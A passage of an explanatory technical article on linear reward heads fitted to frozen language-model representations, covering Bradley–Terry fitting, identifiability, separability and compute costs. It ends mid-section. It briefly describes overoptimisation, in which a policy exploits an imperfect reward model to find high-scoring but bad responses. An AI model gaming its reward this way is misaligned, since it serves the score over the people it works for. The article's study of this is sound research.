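# Linear reward models on frozen language-model representations: the head-only design and its theory

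## What a head-only reward model is

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use these scores to train a language model towards better answers, or to pick the best of several answers. They usually build the reward model from an existing language model. For a head-only reward model, they leave the pretrained network unchanged and fit only a linear function of its internal representation to human judgements. With a network of 2.5 billion parameters, that means fitting about two thousand numbers.

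### Learning a reward from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Its developers then usually train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers that people wrote. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train a reward model that predicts people's choices, then trains the language model against the reward model.

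A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response a person preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking. The label favours GPT-4's answer but doesn't record why. The person may have preferred the correct name, the caution or the greater length. Training a reward model means inferring from many such labels which of these qualities matter to people.

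The best-known early use of the method in a general assistant is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings of 4 to 9 responses for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The resulting reward models predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time, and the choices of contractors outside the training data 69.6% of the time. Disagreement between people is a large part of why accuracies in this field look low to a newcomer.

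### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from labels to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x an unobserved reward r(x, y), and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

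Fitting a reward model means choosing the function r that makes the observed labels most probable, in practice by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. A pair ranked correctly with a reward gap of 3 has a loss of about 0.05, while a pair ranked wrongly by the same gap has a loss of about 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate the fit.

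The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts.

The model also assumes that preferences contain no cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that two labellers disagree only because of random noise around a reward they share. Under these assumptions, disagreement limits accuracy. If two labellers choose independently with the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and agree 72.6% of the time, even the true reward function could predict at most about 84% of individual labels correctly.

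### Backbone, representation and head

These networks are transformers. A transformer represents each token of a text as a vector of d numbers and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. In most language models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector depends on the whole text. An output layer then turns each vector from the last layer into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

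To make a reward model, developers remove that output layer. What remains is the backbone. They run the prompt and the response through it together and take out one vector, the representation φ(x, y), usually from the last token. A small final module, the head, turns this vector into a score. A linear head computes

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y),

where θ is a list of d weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, writes the head as a single line of code: a linear layer with `hidden_size` inputs and one output.

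Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, has 18 layers, vectors of width 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens (*Gemma*, 2024). Its output layer maps a vector of 2,048 numbers to 256,128 scores, and a reward head maps the same vector to a single score. The head needs 2,048 weights, plus one more if the developers add a constant b, which cancels when two responses are compared. The whole model has about 2.5 billion parameters.

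The width d grows much more slowly than the size of the network. The table below shows figures for Gemma, widths that Liu and colleagues list for older models, and figures for two recent Chinese models from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Width d (weights in a linear head) | Model parameters per head weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.5 billion | 2,048 | 1.2 million |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 4,096 | 1.7 million |
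| LLaMA 70B | 70 billion | 8,192 | 8.5 million |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 12,288 | 14 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 4,096 | 69 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 7,168 | 223 million |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 640 times as many parameters as Gemma 2B, but a linear head on it would need only 3.5 times as many weights as one on Gemma 2B.

Linear reward heads can use different feature maps φ. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, documents the common arrangement for models built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2. The backbone rescales the last token's vector in a final normalisation step, and the head multiplies the result by a single row of weights. Li and colleagues, who work with images as well as text, instead average the vectors of all the response's tokens, taken from an intermediate layer between four and twelve layers below the top,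 depending on the backbone.

The choice of φ determines what a linear head can do. Two responses with the same representation get the same score for every θ. If the representations differ but the quality people care about does not vary along any straight direction in the d-dimensional space, no θ will capture it fully.

### What the score is for

The simplest use is best-of-N. The language model samples N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. Every answer requires N generations, and the result can be no better than the best of the N responses.

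The other main use is reinforcement learning, in which the scores change the language model itself. The model in its role as a generator of responses is the policy, π, and the version from before this stage is the reference policy, π₀. Training looks for a policy that maximises

(expected reward) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. The number η sets how strongly reward counts against that constraint. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases it without limit will find responses that score well and are bad. This is overoptimisation, and InstructGPT's developers added their penalty in order to reduce it.

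The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. With η = 1, a response whose reward is higher by 1 gains a factor of e, about 2.7, in its odds against the alternative; with η = 2 the factor is about 7.4. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it sums over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

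Neither use depends on the absolute level of the reward, which comparisons do not determine. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the best-of-N ranking unchanged and cancels against Z(x) in the formula above. Doubling all the scores also leaves the ranking unchanged, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as doubling η.

### Four designs that look alike

The formula θ·φ(x, y) appears in many papers, but it does not specify which parameters training changed. At least four different designs use it or a similar formula.

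**A linear head with the backbone also trained.** Developers usually attach a new linear head and then update every weight in the network. This changes φ during training, so the reward is linear in φ but far from linear in the trained weights. Liu and colleagues say that reward models are often trained end to end in this way. *CRISP* (2026), a recent paper on judging cultural propriety, fully fine-tunes both the backbone and the head of its two reward models, which compute w·h + b from the last token's vector h on Qwen3 backbones of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The notation can easily obscure whether the backbone is trained. For example, *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes the reward as a linear function of the last embedding, but includes the embedding's parameters among those adjusted in training.

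**A linear head on a frozen backbone.** In a head-only reward model, training changes only θ and leaves φ fixed. Li and colleagues train 2,048 weights this way on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL backbone, although they replace human labels with pairs made of a real image caption and a deliberately corrupted copy.

**A small nonlinear head on a frozen backbone.** The head can instead be a small neural network. It can capture patterns in φ that a weighted sum cannot, but it has more parameters and is harder to fit. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, compared both kinds of head on one frozen 2.6-billion-parameter model, using HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. The linear head picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time and a small nonlinear network 64.9%. *IntelliAsk* (2026) puts small transformers on top of a frozen gpt-oss-20b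 to rate questions about research papers. Its average accuracy was 72%, against 73% when training also updated the backbone. Its heads learn from rubric labels rather than comparisons, so this result applies only loosely to ordinary reward models. Results for "frozen" reward models often come from nonlinear heads, and those results are not evidence about linear ones.

**A frozen backbone with LoRA inside it.** LoRA, a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a small trainable correction BA to it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) uses LoRA in the encoder of a reward model and correctly describes the base weights as frozen. But the corrections act inside the network, so the representation φ still changes with training, as it does in full fine-tuning.

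The theory assumes that φ stays fixed and that the head is linear, so it applies only to a linear head on a frozen backbone.

### From the design to the assumption

Initially, theorists fixed φ for convenience, without claiming that their mathematics described what developers did. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward equals θ*·φ(x, y), where θ* is unknown and φ is known and fixed. They suggest that one usually gets φ by removing the last layer of a pretrained model. In a footnote, they acknowledge that InstructGPT's reward learning can also train φ, and say that they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis.

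Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, also assume linear realisability, but they connect it more strongly to practice to defend it. They write that freezing a pretrained backbone and learning a light head is a widely used implementation, and that "under this head only design, linear reward modeling becomes a natural approximation" that links the practical pipeline to a tractable theory. The design may not be widely used for reward models, however, since Liu and colleagues, including Sun, report in their survey that developers train the whole network end to end.

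The argument also combines two separate questions. The first is whether a linear head on a frozen backbone ranks responses well enough, compared with a fine-tuned reward model, to be worth using for what it saves. Experiments can answer this. The second is whether the linearity assumption is true, meaning that some θ* reproduces people's actual reward for every prompt and response. Freezing the backbone guarantees that the fitted reward is linear in φ, but it doesn't make human preferences linear in φ. A head can still be useful when they are not.

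Cho and Sun freeze Gemma 2B, train 2,049 parameters, and remark that the design has a "natural performance ceiling" because the backbone does not adapt. This remark conflicts with the assumption that the true reward is linear in the frozen representation. Under that assumption, a linear head trained on enough well-spread comparisons would approach the best accuracy any reward model could reach, and adapting the backbone could not raise that limit.

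## Fitting the head: logistic regression on feature differences

With the backbone frozen, every response has a fixed representation, so fitting the head is logistic regression on feature differences, an old and well-understood statistical problem. The derivation is short and also shows which parts of a reward cannot be learned from comparisons.

### The loss and its derivatives

Take the i-th comparison and subtract the losing response's representation from the winning one's:

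zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, y_w) − φ(xᵢ, y_l).

Because the reward is linear, the reward gap between the two responses is θ·zᵢ. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the observed label a probability of pᵢ = σ(θ·zᵢ), and the loss becomes

L(θ) = mean over i of log(1 + e^(−θ·zᵢ)).

Differentiating once gives the gradient,

∇L(θ) = −(mean over i of (1 − pᵢ) zᵢ).

A step of gradient descent therefore moves θ towards each winner-minus-loser difference, in proportion to the probability that the head still gives to the wrong answer. A pair that the head ranks correctly with a gap of 3 pulls with a weight of 0.05, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap pulls with a weight of 0.95. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives:

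∇²L(θ) = mean over i of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The matrix zᵢzᵢᵀ contains all products of two entries of zᵢ. Without the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the Hessian would be the average of these matrices, called the difference covariance Σ. Each factor is at most 1/4, when pᵢ = 1/2, and falls to 0.045 at a gap of 3, so pairs with large gaps add little information about θ. Zhu and colleagues bound the lengths of φ and θ, which caps the gap. The factors then have a positive minimum γ, and the Hessian is at least γΣ in every direction. They use this inequality to derive their error bounds. The minimum γ falls quickly as the cap rises, from 0.045 for a maximum gap of 3 to 0.000045 for a maximum gap of 10.

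Fitting the head is logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs. Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical features, and its use for modeling comparisons is much older than language models. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall modeled a competitor's ability as a linear combination of features in 1973, and Böckenholt treated the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of logistic regression in 1988.

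Unlike most logistic regressions, this one has no intercept. An intercept b would give the first-listed response a probability σ(b) of beating an identical copy of itself, which is a preference for position. It would also ruin the fit here, because every row is a winner minus a loser and so every label is "yes". A program that adds an intercept by default can then drive the loss toward zero by raising b, without fitting θ.

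### Why the problem is convex

The curvature of the loss along any direction v is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·zᵢ)², which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest achievable loss from any starting point.

If the backbone is trained as well, the loss is no longer convex, because θ then multiplies features that are also changing. The smallest example has one backbone weight w and one head weight θ, with a reward gap of θw on a single comparison. The gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31 at both θ = w = 1 and θ = w = −1, but at the midpoint, θ = w = 0, the loss is 0.69. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at the midpoint is also zero, so a gradient-based optimiser that starts there never moves, although the loss is lower on two sides. Zhu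 and colleagues show that the true parameters still minimise the expected loss when the reward is nonlinear, but training is no longer guaranteed to find them.

Convexity makes the result less sensitive to training settings. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, temperature and weight decay for their linear head on a frozen vision-language model. All 540 correctly ranked at least 99.5% of pairs similar to the training pairs, and choosing among them changed accuracy on an outside benchmark by 0.03 percentage points. They caution that AdamW, the optimiser they used, does not minimise a fixed penalised loss, so the convex theory does not exactly determine the final weights of their heads.

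### What comparisons cannot determine

Some changes to the reward leave every gap θ·zᵢ, and therefore the loss, unchanged. We can't use the data to choose between the original reward and the changed one.

One such change, described in the previous section, is adding a constant to every score for one prompt. As a result, a linear head's weight is undetermined for any feature that always has the same value, as Liu, Shi and Sun note, and for any feature that depends only on the prompt.

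For example, suppose a direction in the representation encodes only whether the prompt is about medicine, so it has the same value for every response to that prompt. Its weight could be 0 or 50 without affecting any comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects rather than by its raw score. Neither gap matters for best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

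A direction is more dangerous when the compared responses just happen never to differ along it. If both responses in every training pair were in English, the data don't determine the weight on "is in English", and that weight starts to matter as soon as the policy answers in French. Formally, the data leave a direction v undetermined exactly when Σv = 0. This always happens when there are fewer comparisons than features. For example, 1,000 comparisons on Gemma 2B's 2,048 features leave at least 1,048 independent directions undetermined. The data also determine many directions only weakly, because the compared responses barely differ along them.

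Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this problem for reward learning in general and point out that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. For a linear head, more comparisons help with a missing direction only if they vary that direction.

Zhu and colleagues make θ unique by requiring the weights to sum to zero. This works when each feature marks one possible response and the comparisons link all the responses into one network, because the comparisons then determine the weights up to a constant added to all of them. A transformer's features lack this structure, so their undetermined directions can lie anywhere, and one has to compute them from Σ.

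Comparing responses across prompts would also determine how scores for different prompts relate. Li and colleagues do this in training by treating every preferred response in a batch of eight pairs as better than every rejected one, including those for other images. If scores are unrestricted, the cross-pair terms of their loss leave undetermined only a single constant added to every score. But the extra information comes from their pairing rule, since nobody judged that a preferred caption of one image is better than a rejected caption of another.

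### An example with three features

Suppose φ has three features. Labellers compare 100 pairs of responses whose features differ by (1, 0, 0), and the response with more of the first feature wins 73 times. They compare another 100 pairs whose features differ by (0, 1, 0), and the response with more of the second feature wins 62 times. The third feature never varies.

Each comparison involves only one weight, so the gradient splits into separate equations. For the first weight it is zero when σ(θ₁) = 0.73, and for the second when σ(θ₂) = 0.62. Inverting the logistic function gives

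θ₁ = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99 and θ₂ = ln(62/38) ≈ 0.49.

The standard errors come from the curvature. For m comparisons with winning share p, the standard error is 1/√(m p(1 − p)), which is 0.23 for θ₁ and 0.21 for θ₂. No comparison involves θ₃, so its gradient and curvature are zero and all values of θ₃ fit equally well.

In a new pair whose difference is (1, −1, 0), the first response has more of the first feature and the second response has more of the second. The predicted gap is 0.99 − 0.49, or about 0.51 using the unrounded weights, so the first response should win about 62% of the time. This prediction assumes that the two features contribute independently and additively, which the 200 comparisons cannot test because none of them varies both features. Even if the assumption holds, sampling error gives the gap a standard error of 0.31, so a 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 48%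 to 75%.

The fit gives no prediction for a pair that differs by (0, 0, 1), because the win rate is σ(θ₃), which could be anything between 0 and 1.

These standard errors assume independent comparisons. In InstructGPT's data, each ranking yields six or more comparisons that share responses and a labeller, so the simple formula no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the right θ with enough data. They also derive the correct large-sample variance, which is larger than the variance from modelling each ranking as a whole.

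### Separable data and the quadratic penalty

Suppose labellers add one more comparison to the example, with a difference of (0, 0, 1), and the response with the third feature wins. The best θ₃ is now infinite, because any increase in it raises the probability of that label and leaves the others unchanged. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes the same failure, in which maximum likelihood can give an infinite reward to an option that appears in a single comparison.

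The general condition is separability, meaning that some θ ranks every training pair correctly. Then 2θ does too, with gaps twice as large and a lower loss, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. As Candès and Sur (2018) explain in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, a finite solution also fails to exist if some θ ranks no pair wrongly but ties on some of them, as with the extra comparison above. A finite and unique fit requires overlap, meaning that every nonzero θ ranks at least one pair correctly and at least one wrongly.

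Overlap depends mainly on the ratio of features to comparisons. For Gaussian features, Candès and Sur prove that there is a sharp threshold between overlap and separability, which is the same with or without an intercept. When d and n are both large and the labels are coin flips, the data are almost certainly separable if d exceeds n/2. A head on Gemma 2B's 2,048 features can therefore almost always fit fewer than about 4,100 random labels perfectly, so its accuracy on that few training pairs is uninformative.

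When the labels do depend on the features, separation becomes easier and the threshold falls. By the previous section's estimate, even the true reward function could predict at most about 84% of individual labels. At that signal strength, Candès and Sur's formula puts the threshold at d/n ≈ 0.27, or about 7,500 comparisons for 2,048 features. Real representations are not Gaussian, although *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to the wider family of elliptical distributions. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for training linear classifiers on language models' hidden states, reports that labelled hidden states are often nearly separable. However, its classifiers detect concepts in single texts, and human preference labels are usually noisier than concept labels.

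The usual remedy is to add a quadratic penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the loss always has exactly one finite minimizer, whether or not the data are separable and even if n is smaller than d. The table shows the effect on the example with 201 comparisons.

| Penalty λ | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | Predicted win rate for (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 56% |
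| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.17 | 76% |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.81 | 94% |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.49 | infinite | 100% |

The first two weights hardly depend on λ because a hundred comparisons support each of them, but the third depends on it almost entirely. Without the extra comparison, the penalty would set θ₃ to exactly zero by convention, and the head would ignore the third feature without any evidence that it is irrelevant.

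Separability also affects reinforcement learning, where the scale of the scores matters. When the data are separable, the labels do not fix that scale, so how strongly the reward pulls the policy away from its reference depends on λ or on when training stops.

The penalty's effect also depends on the units of the features. A feature with small numerical values needs a large weight to have any influence, and the penalty suppresses large weights. *RAPTOR* therefore rescales each feature using only training data. It then picks λ by accuracy on held-out data and refits on all the data, with λ reduced in proportion to the larger sample.

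### Tracing a score to its comparisons

At the minimum of the penalised loss the gradient is zero. Rearranging that condition gives

θ = Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ, with αᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/(λn),

where Σᵢ here means a sum over all comparisons. The head is a weighted sum of the training differences, and the largest weights belong to the pairs it still ranks wrongly. The score of any response is then

r(x, y) = Σᵢ αᵢ (zᵢ·φ(x, y)).

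Each training comparison contributes its weight times the similarity between its difference vector and the new response. In the example with λ = 0.01, a response with features (1, 0, 0) scores 0.90. The 73 comparisons that the first feature won add 10.5, and the 27 that it lost subtract 9.6. Each loss counts about 2.5 times as much as each win because the head assigns the losses a lower probability.

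*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2018) proves this decomposition for the last layer of any neural network with such a penalty. The theorem also covers networks with a trained backbone, but in those networks the features depend on the training data, so the sum leaves out part of each example's influence. In a head-only model, φ is not trained on the comparisons, so all of their influence passes through the weights αᵢ. The formula holds only at an exact minimum, so Yeh and colleagues recommend finishing training with a more precise optimiser.

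The weights can help find wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task that classified images as cars or horses, then checked the training images in order of weight. They found about as many wrong labels as with influence functions, which take more computation, and correcting them raised test accuracy more than with any other order they tried. In a reward model, a comparison has a large weight when the head's prediction conflicts with the person's choice. The label may be wrong, or the person may have noticed something missing from the representation.

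The decomposition also explains why a head learns any systematic difference between winners and losers, intended or not. Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human-written captions over model-written ones for the same images. The two sets differed in length and style as well as accuracy. The head was right on only 36% of pairs in a benchmark where chance is 50%, and it consistently preferred captions with more invented details. They also split one set of corrupted captions according to whether a separate image-matching model could detect the corruption. Heads trained on the two halves had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

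Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, trace scores differently, by looking for a few training differences whose weighted average equals the response's representation, with positive weights that sum to one. The response's reward is then the same weighted average of the reward gaps in those comparisons. If no such average exists, they use the nearest point that has one. They then make the reward model unlearn the comparisons they found. Their reasoning assumes that training gives every comparison a high reward gap. This fails when labels conflict, as in the example, where 27 of the comparisons end up with a gap of −0.90. They also explain the score of a single response, which includes the arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt. Applying either method to the difference between two responses removes that part.

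### The head as a direction in the network

The weights θ also define a direction in the space of representations, and projecting a vector of the same width onto θ measures how far it points in that direction. A transformer computes a token's final vector by starting with the token's embedding and adding the outputs of an attention step and a small feed-forward network at each layer. *reward-lens* projects this running sum for the last token onto θ after every layer, which shows where in the network a preference forms. It can also split the final projection into one contribution per component.

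The final normalisation layer complicates both uses. In many current models it divides the vector h by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size, and multiplies each entry by a fixed learned factor. One can merge the learned factors into θ, but the division differs from response to response. Suppose θ is (1, 0) and two responses have vectors (3, 1) and (4, 8) before normalisation. Their projections are 3 and 4, so the second seems better. Normalisation divides the first vector by 2.2 and the second by 6.3, so the actual scores are 1.3 and 0.6, and the order reverses. To split a score exactly, one has to divide all the contributions by that response's root mean square. *reward-lens* leaves out the normalisation when it projects intermediate layers but keeps it when it computes actual rewards, a small inconsistency that its documentation acknowledges. For the same reason, developers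 fitting a head must take φ from the same side of the normalisation layer in training and in use. Accuracy also depends considerably on which layer they take φ from.

Even an exact split of the score among components does not show which components caused it. *reward-lens* compared each component's contribution with the effect of swapping its output between the preferred and rejected responses, in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In a helpfulness comparison on Skywork, the last feed-forward network contributed most to the score, but swapping the first one's output had the largest effect. Over three comparisons per model, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Early layers contribute little to the score directly, but all later layers depend on their output. Both models came from ordinary reward-model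 training, but the mismatch would also arise in the head-only design, because the computation that produces φ is just as nonlinear when its weights are frozen.

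## What freezing the backbone saves and makes possible

A frozen backbone always turns the same text into the same vector, so developers can run each response through it once, store the vector, and fit any number of heads without loading the backbone again.

### Computing the representations once

A dataset of 100,000 comparisons in which no response appears twice has 200,000 response vectors to store. For Gemma 2B, where d = 2,048, at two bytes per number, they take up 200,000 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 0.8 gigabytes, roughly a sixth of the space the model's weights need. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where d = 7,168, the same data would take 2.9 gigabytes. The files are small because the head uses only one vector per response. Storing a vector for every token, at 500 tokens per response, would take 410 gigabytes for Gemma 2B.

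In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared the time taken by small reward models that use stored vectors with the time taken by language models trained as reward models. Each time covers training on 10,000 samples and evaluation on 4,000.

| Reward model | CPU | Tesla V100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees on stored vectors | 8 seconds | – |
| Small neural network on stored vectors | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
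| GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma 2B with LoRA | – | 4,755 seconds |

Neither of the small models is linear, but a linear head should be at least as quick to fit, because it has about 2,000 parameters on the same vectors, while the neural network has almost 600,000.

The times for the small models exclude the forward pass through Gemma 2B that produced the vectors. By the usual estimate, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass that computes gradients takes about four more. Computing the representations therefore takes about a third of the operations needed for one round of full fine-tuning on the same texts. For a single reward model fitted once, freezing the backbone reduces computation by a factor of about three, not the factor of hundreds one might infer from the table. It also saves memory, since full fine-tuning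 has to store a gradient and usually two running averages for every weight.

Freezing the backbone saves the most compute when training or scoring is repeated many times. To check an earlier finding that averaging several reward models reduces overoptimisation, Sun and colleagues varied the task, the language model, the number of comparisons and the share of wrong labels. They trained 12,000 small models in about 22 hours on one 128-core CPU server. At up to 4,755 seconds each, 12,000 LoRA runs could have taken almost two years on a single V100. Evaluation is faster too. Testing best-of-500 selection on 2,000 prompts, for three language models and two tasks, requires scoring 6 million responses, which they estimate would take over 100 GPU hours with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. With stored vectors, scoring the million responses for one language model and one task typically takes less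 than a minute.

Refitting takes little compute, which also makes routine precautions practical, such as choosing the penalty λ by cross-validation or removing one labeller's comparisons to see what changes. However, the stored vectors are specific to one backbone, one layer and one prompt format, and changing any of these means recomputing every vector.

### What stays expensive

Storing representations helps only with responses that already exist. A new response needs its own forward pass, so scoring it takes as much compute as with a fully fine-tuned reward model of the same size. In reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new responses, and scoring them can take much more compute than freezing the backbone saves in training the reward model.

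One way to avoid this is to use the policy's own hidden states as φ. By the end of a response, the policy has already computed a vector for the last word, which it used to predict that the response was over. Sun and colleagues point out that a head on these vectors needs no second language model. This cuts total computing time by less than half, but the operator no longer has to keep a second large model in memory.

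The shortcut works for best-of-N, where the policy stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change, so its hidden states drift away from those on which the head was fitted. But the reference policy doesn't change, and training usually runs it over every sampled response anyway to compute the KL penalty. A head on the reference policy could take its φ from that pass with almost no extra computation. This would prevent the developers from choosing a stronger backbone for judging than the model they started from.

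### Q-Probe

Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*, built a whole method on this idea. Their probe is a linear function Q(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) of a language model's hidden state. To answer a prompt, the system samples k responses and picks response i with probability

exp(Q(x, yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(Q(x, yⱼ)/β).

With β close to zero, this is best-of-N. As k grows, the choice approaches the exact solution of the KL-constrained objective given earlier, with η = 1/β. Sampling and reweighting can therefore replace reinforcement learning, and the method needs only samples and embeddings from the language model.

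The first experiments used short programming problems, where a response earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests. Code Llama 7B solved 29% of the test problems with a single sample. Using a probe trained on 464 problems to choose among 48 samples raised this to 46%. A LoRA-tuned reward model choosing among as many samples reached only 34%, and fine-tuning the language model on its own correct solutions reached 42%. The probe still reached about 40% with 50 training problems.

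The training loss mattered a great deal. Probes that predicted each response's reward separately reached only 38% to 40%, partly because they learned which problems were hard, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same problem. The best loss contrasted several answers to one problem, and Bradley–Terry comparisons have the same advantage.

Li, Jelassi and colleagues fitted the probe to about 40,000 human preference pairs, 20% of the available data, and found that adding more hardly helped. GPT-4 judged the outputs against the preferred responses in the dataset. The starting model's outputs won 37.9% of the time, and the outputs chosen by the probe won 50.1%. Outputs from DPO and KTO, which fine-tune the language model directly on preference data, won 45.0% and 51.5%. Probes with two or three layers overfitted and did worse than the linear one.

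These comparisons favour the probe in one respect, because it chose among 48 samples while the fine-tuned models produced one. Training the probe takes seconds instead of hours, but every later answer takes more computation. The gain also depends on access to good hidden states. OpenAI's interface did not provide them for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used vectors from an open model, and the share of programming problems solved rose only from 65% to 69%.

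### One head per criterion

Once φ is available, a second head adds only d weights and one dot product. Developers can therefore score several qualities separately and decide afterwards how to weigh them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* with ArmoRM, which has 19 linear heads for criteria such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They fitted the heads to numerical ratings by ordinary linear regression on a CPU, using saved vectors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Ratings carry more information than comparisons because they record the size of the difference between two responses and fix the absolute level of the score. A pair rated 1 and 5 yields the same comparison label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

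A small neural network, the gate, then reads the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights gᵢ(x) that sum to one. A question that invites a dangerous answer can give safety a large weight, while a mathematics problem can give it almost none. Most of the criteria correlated with length, so the researchers subtracted a multiple λᵢ of the verbosity score from each. The final reward is

r(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) (wᵢ − λᵢ w_verbosity)·φ(x, y),

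where wᵢ is the head for criterion i. For any one prompt this is a linear head, but its direction changes from prompt to prompt. ArmoRM as a whole is therefore not linear in φ, and a theory with a single θ* does not cover it.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The Bradley–Terry reward model from which it took its backbone scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The new heads and gate learned from many additional datasets, so the 5.4-point gain is not due to the architecture alone. Freezing the backbone avoided training it again, but it had already gone through full reward-model training once.

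Later researchers have mostly used ArmoRM as a source of ready-made criteria. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes its outputs into training preferences for a 1-billion-parameter model, then tests the model on five criteria, three of which were not used in training. The *reward-lens* library compares ArmoRM's internals with those of Skywork, which has a single head. In Skywork, the gap between preferred and rejected responses reaches half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, this happens earlier on average and at much more variable depths, which the library's documentation attributes to the gate.

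### One head per person

A single reward function averages over people who disagree. Giving each person a separate θ would solve that, but nobody will supply enough comparisons. With d = 4,096, just reaching the separability threshold, about two comparisons per weight, takes over 8,000 from each person.

The usual answer is to let people share a few directions. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe* (a name easily confused with LoRA), write person u's reward as

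r_u(x, y) = w_u·Aφ(x, y) = (Aᵀw_u)·φ(x, y).

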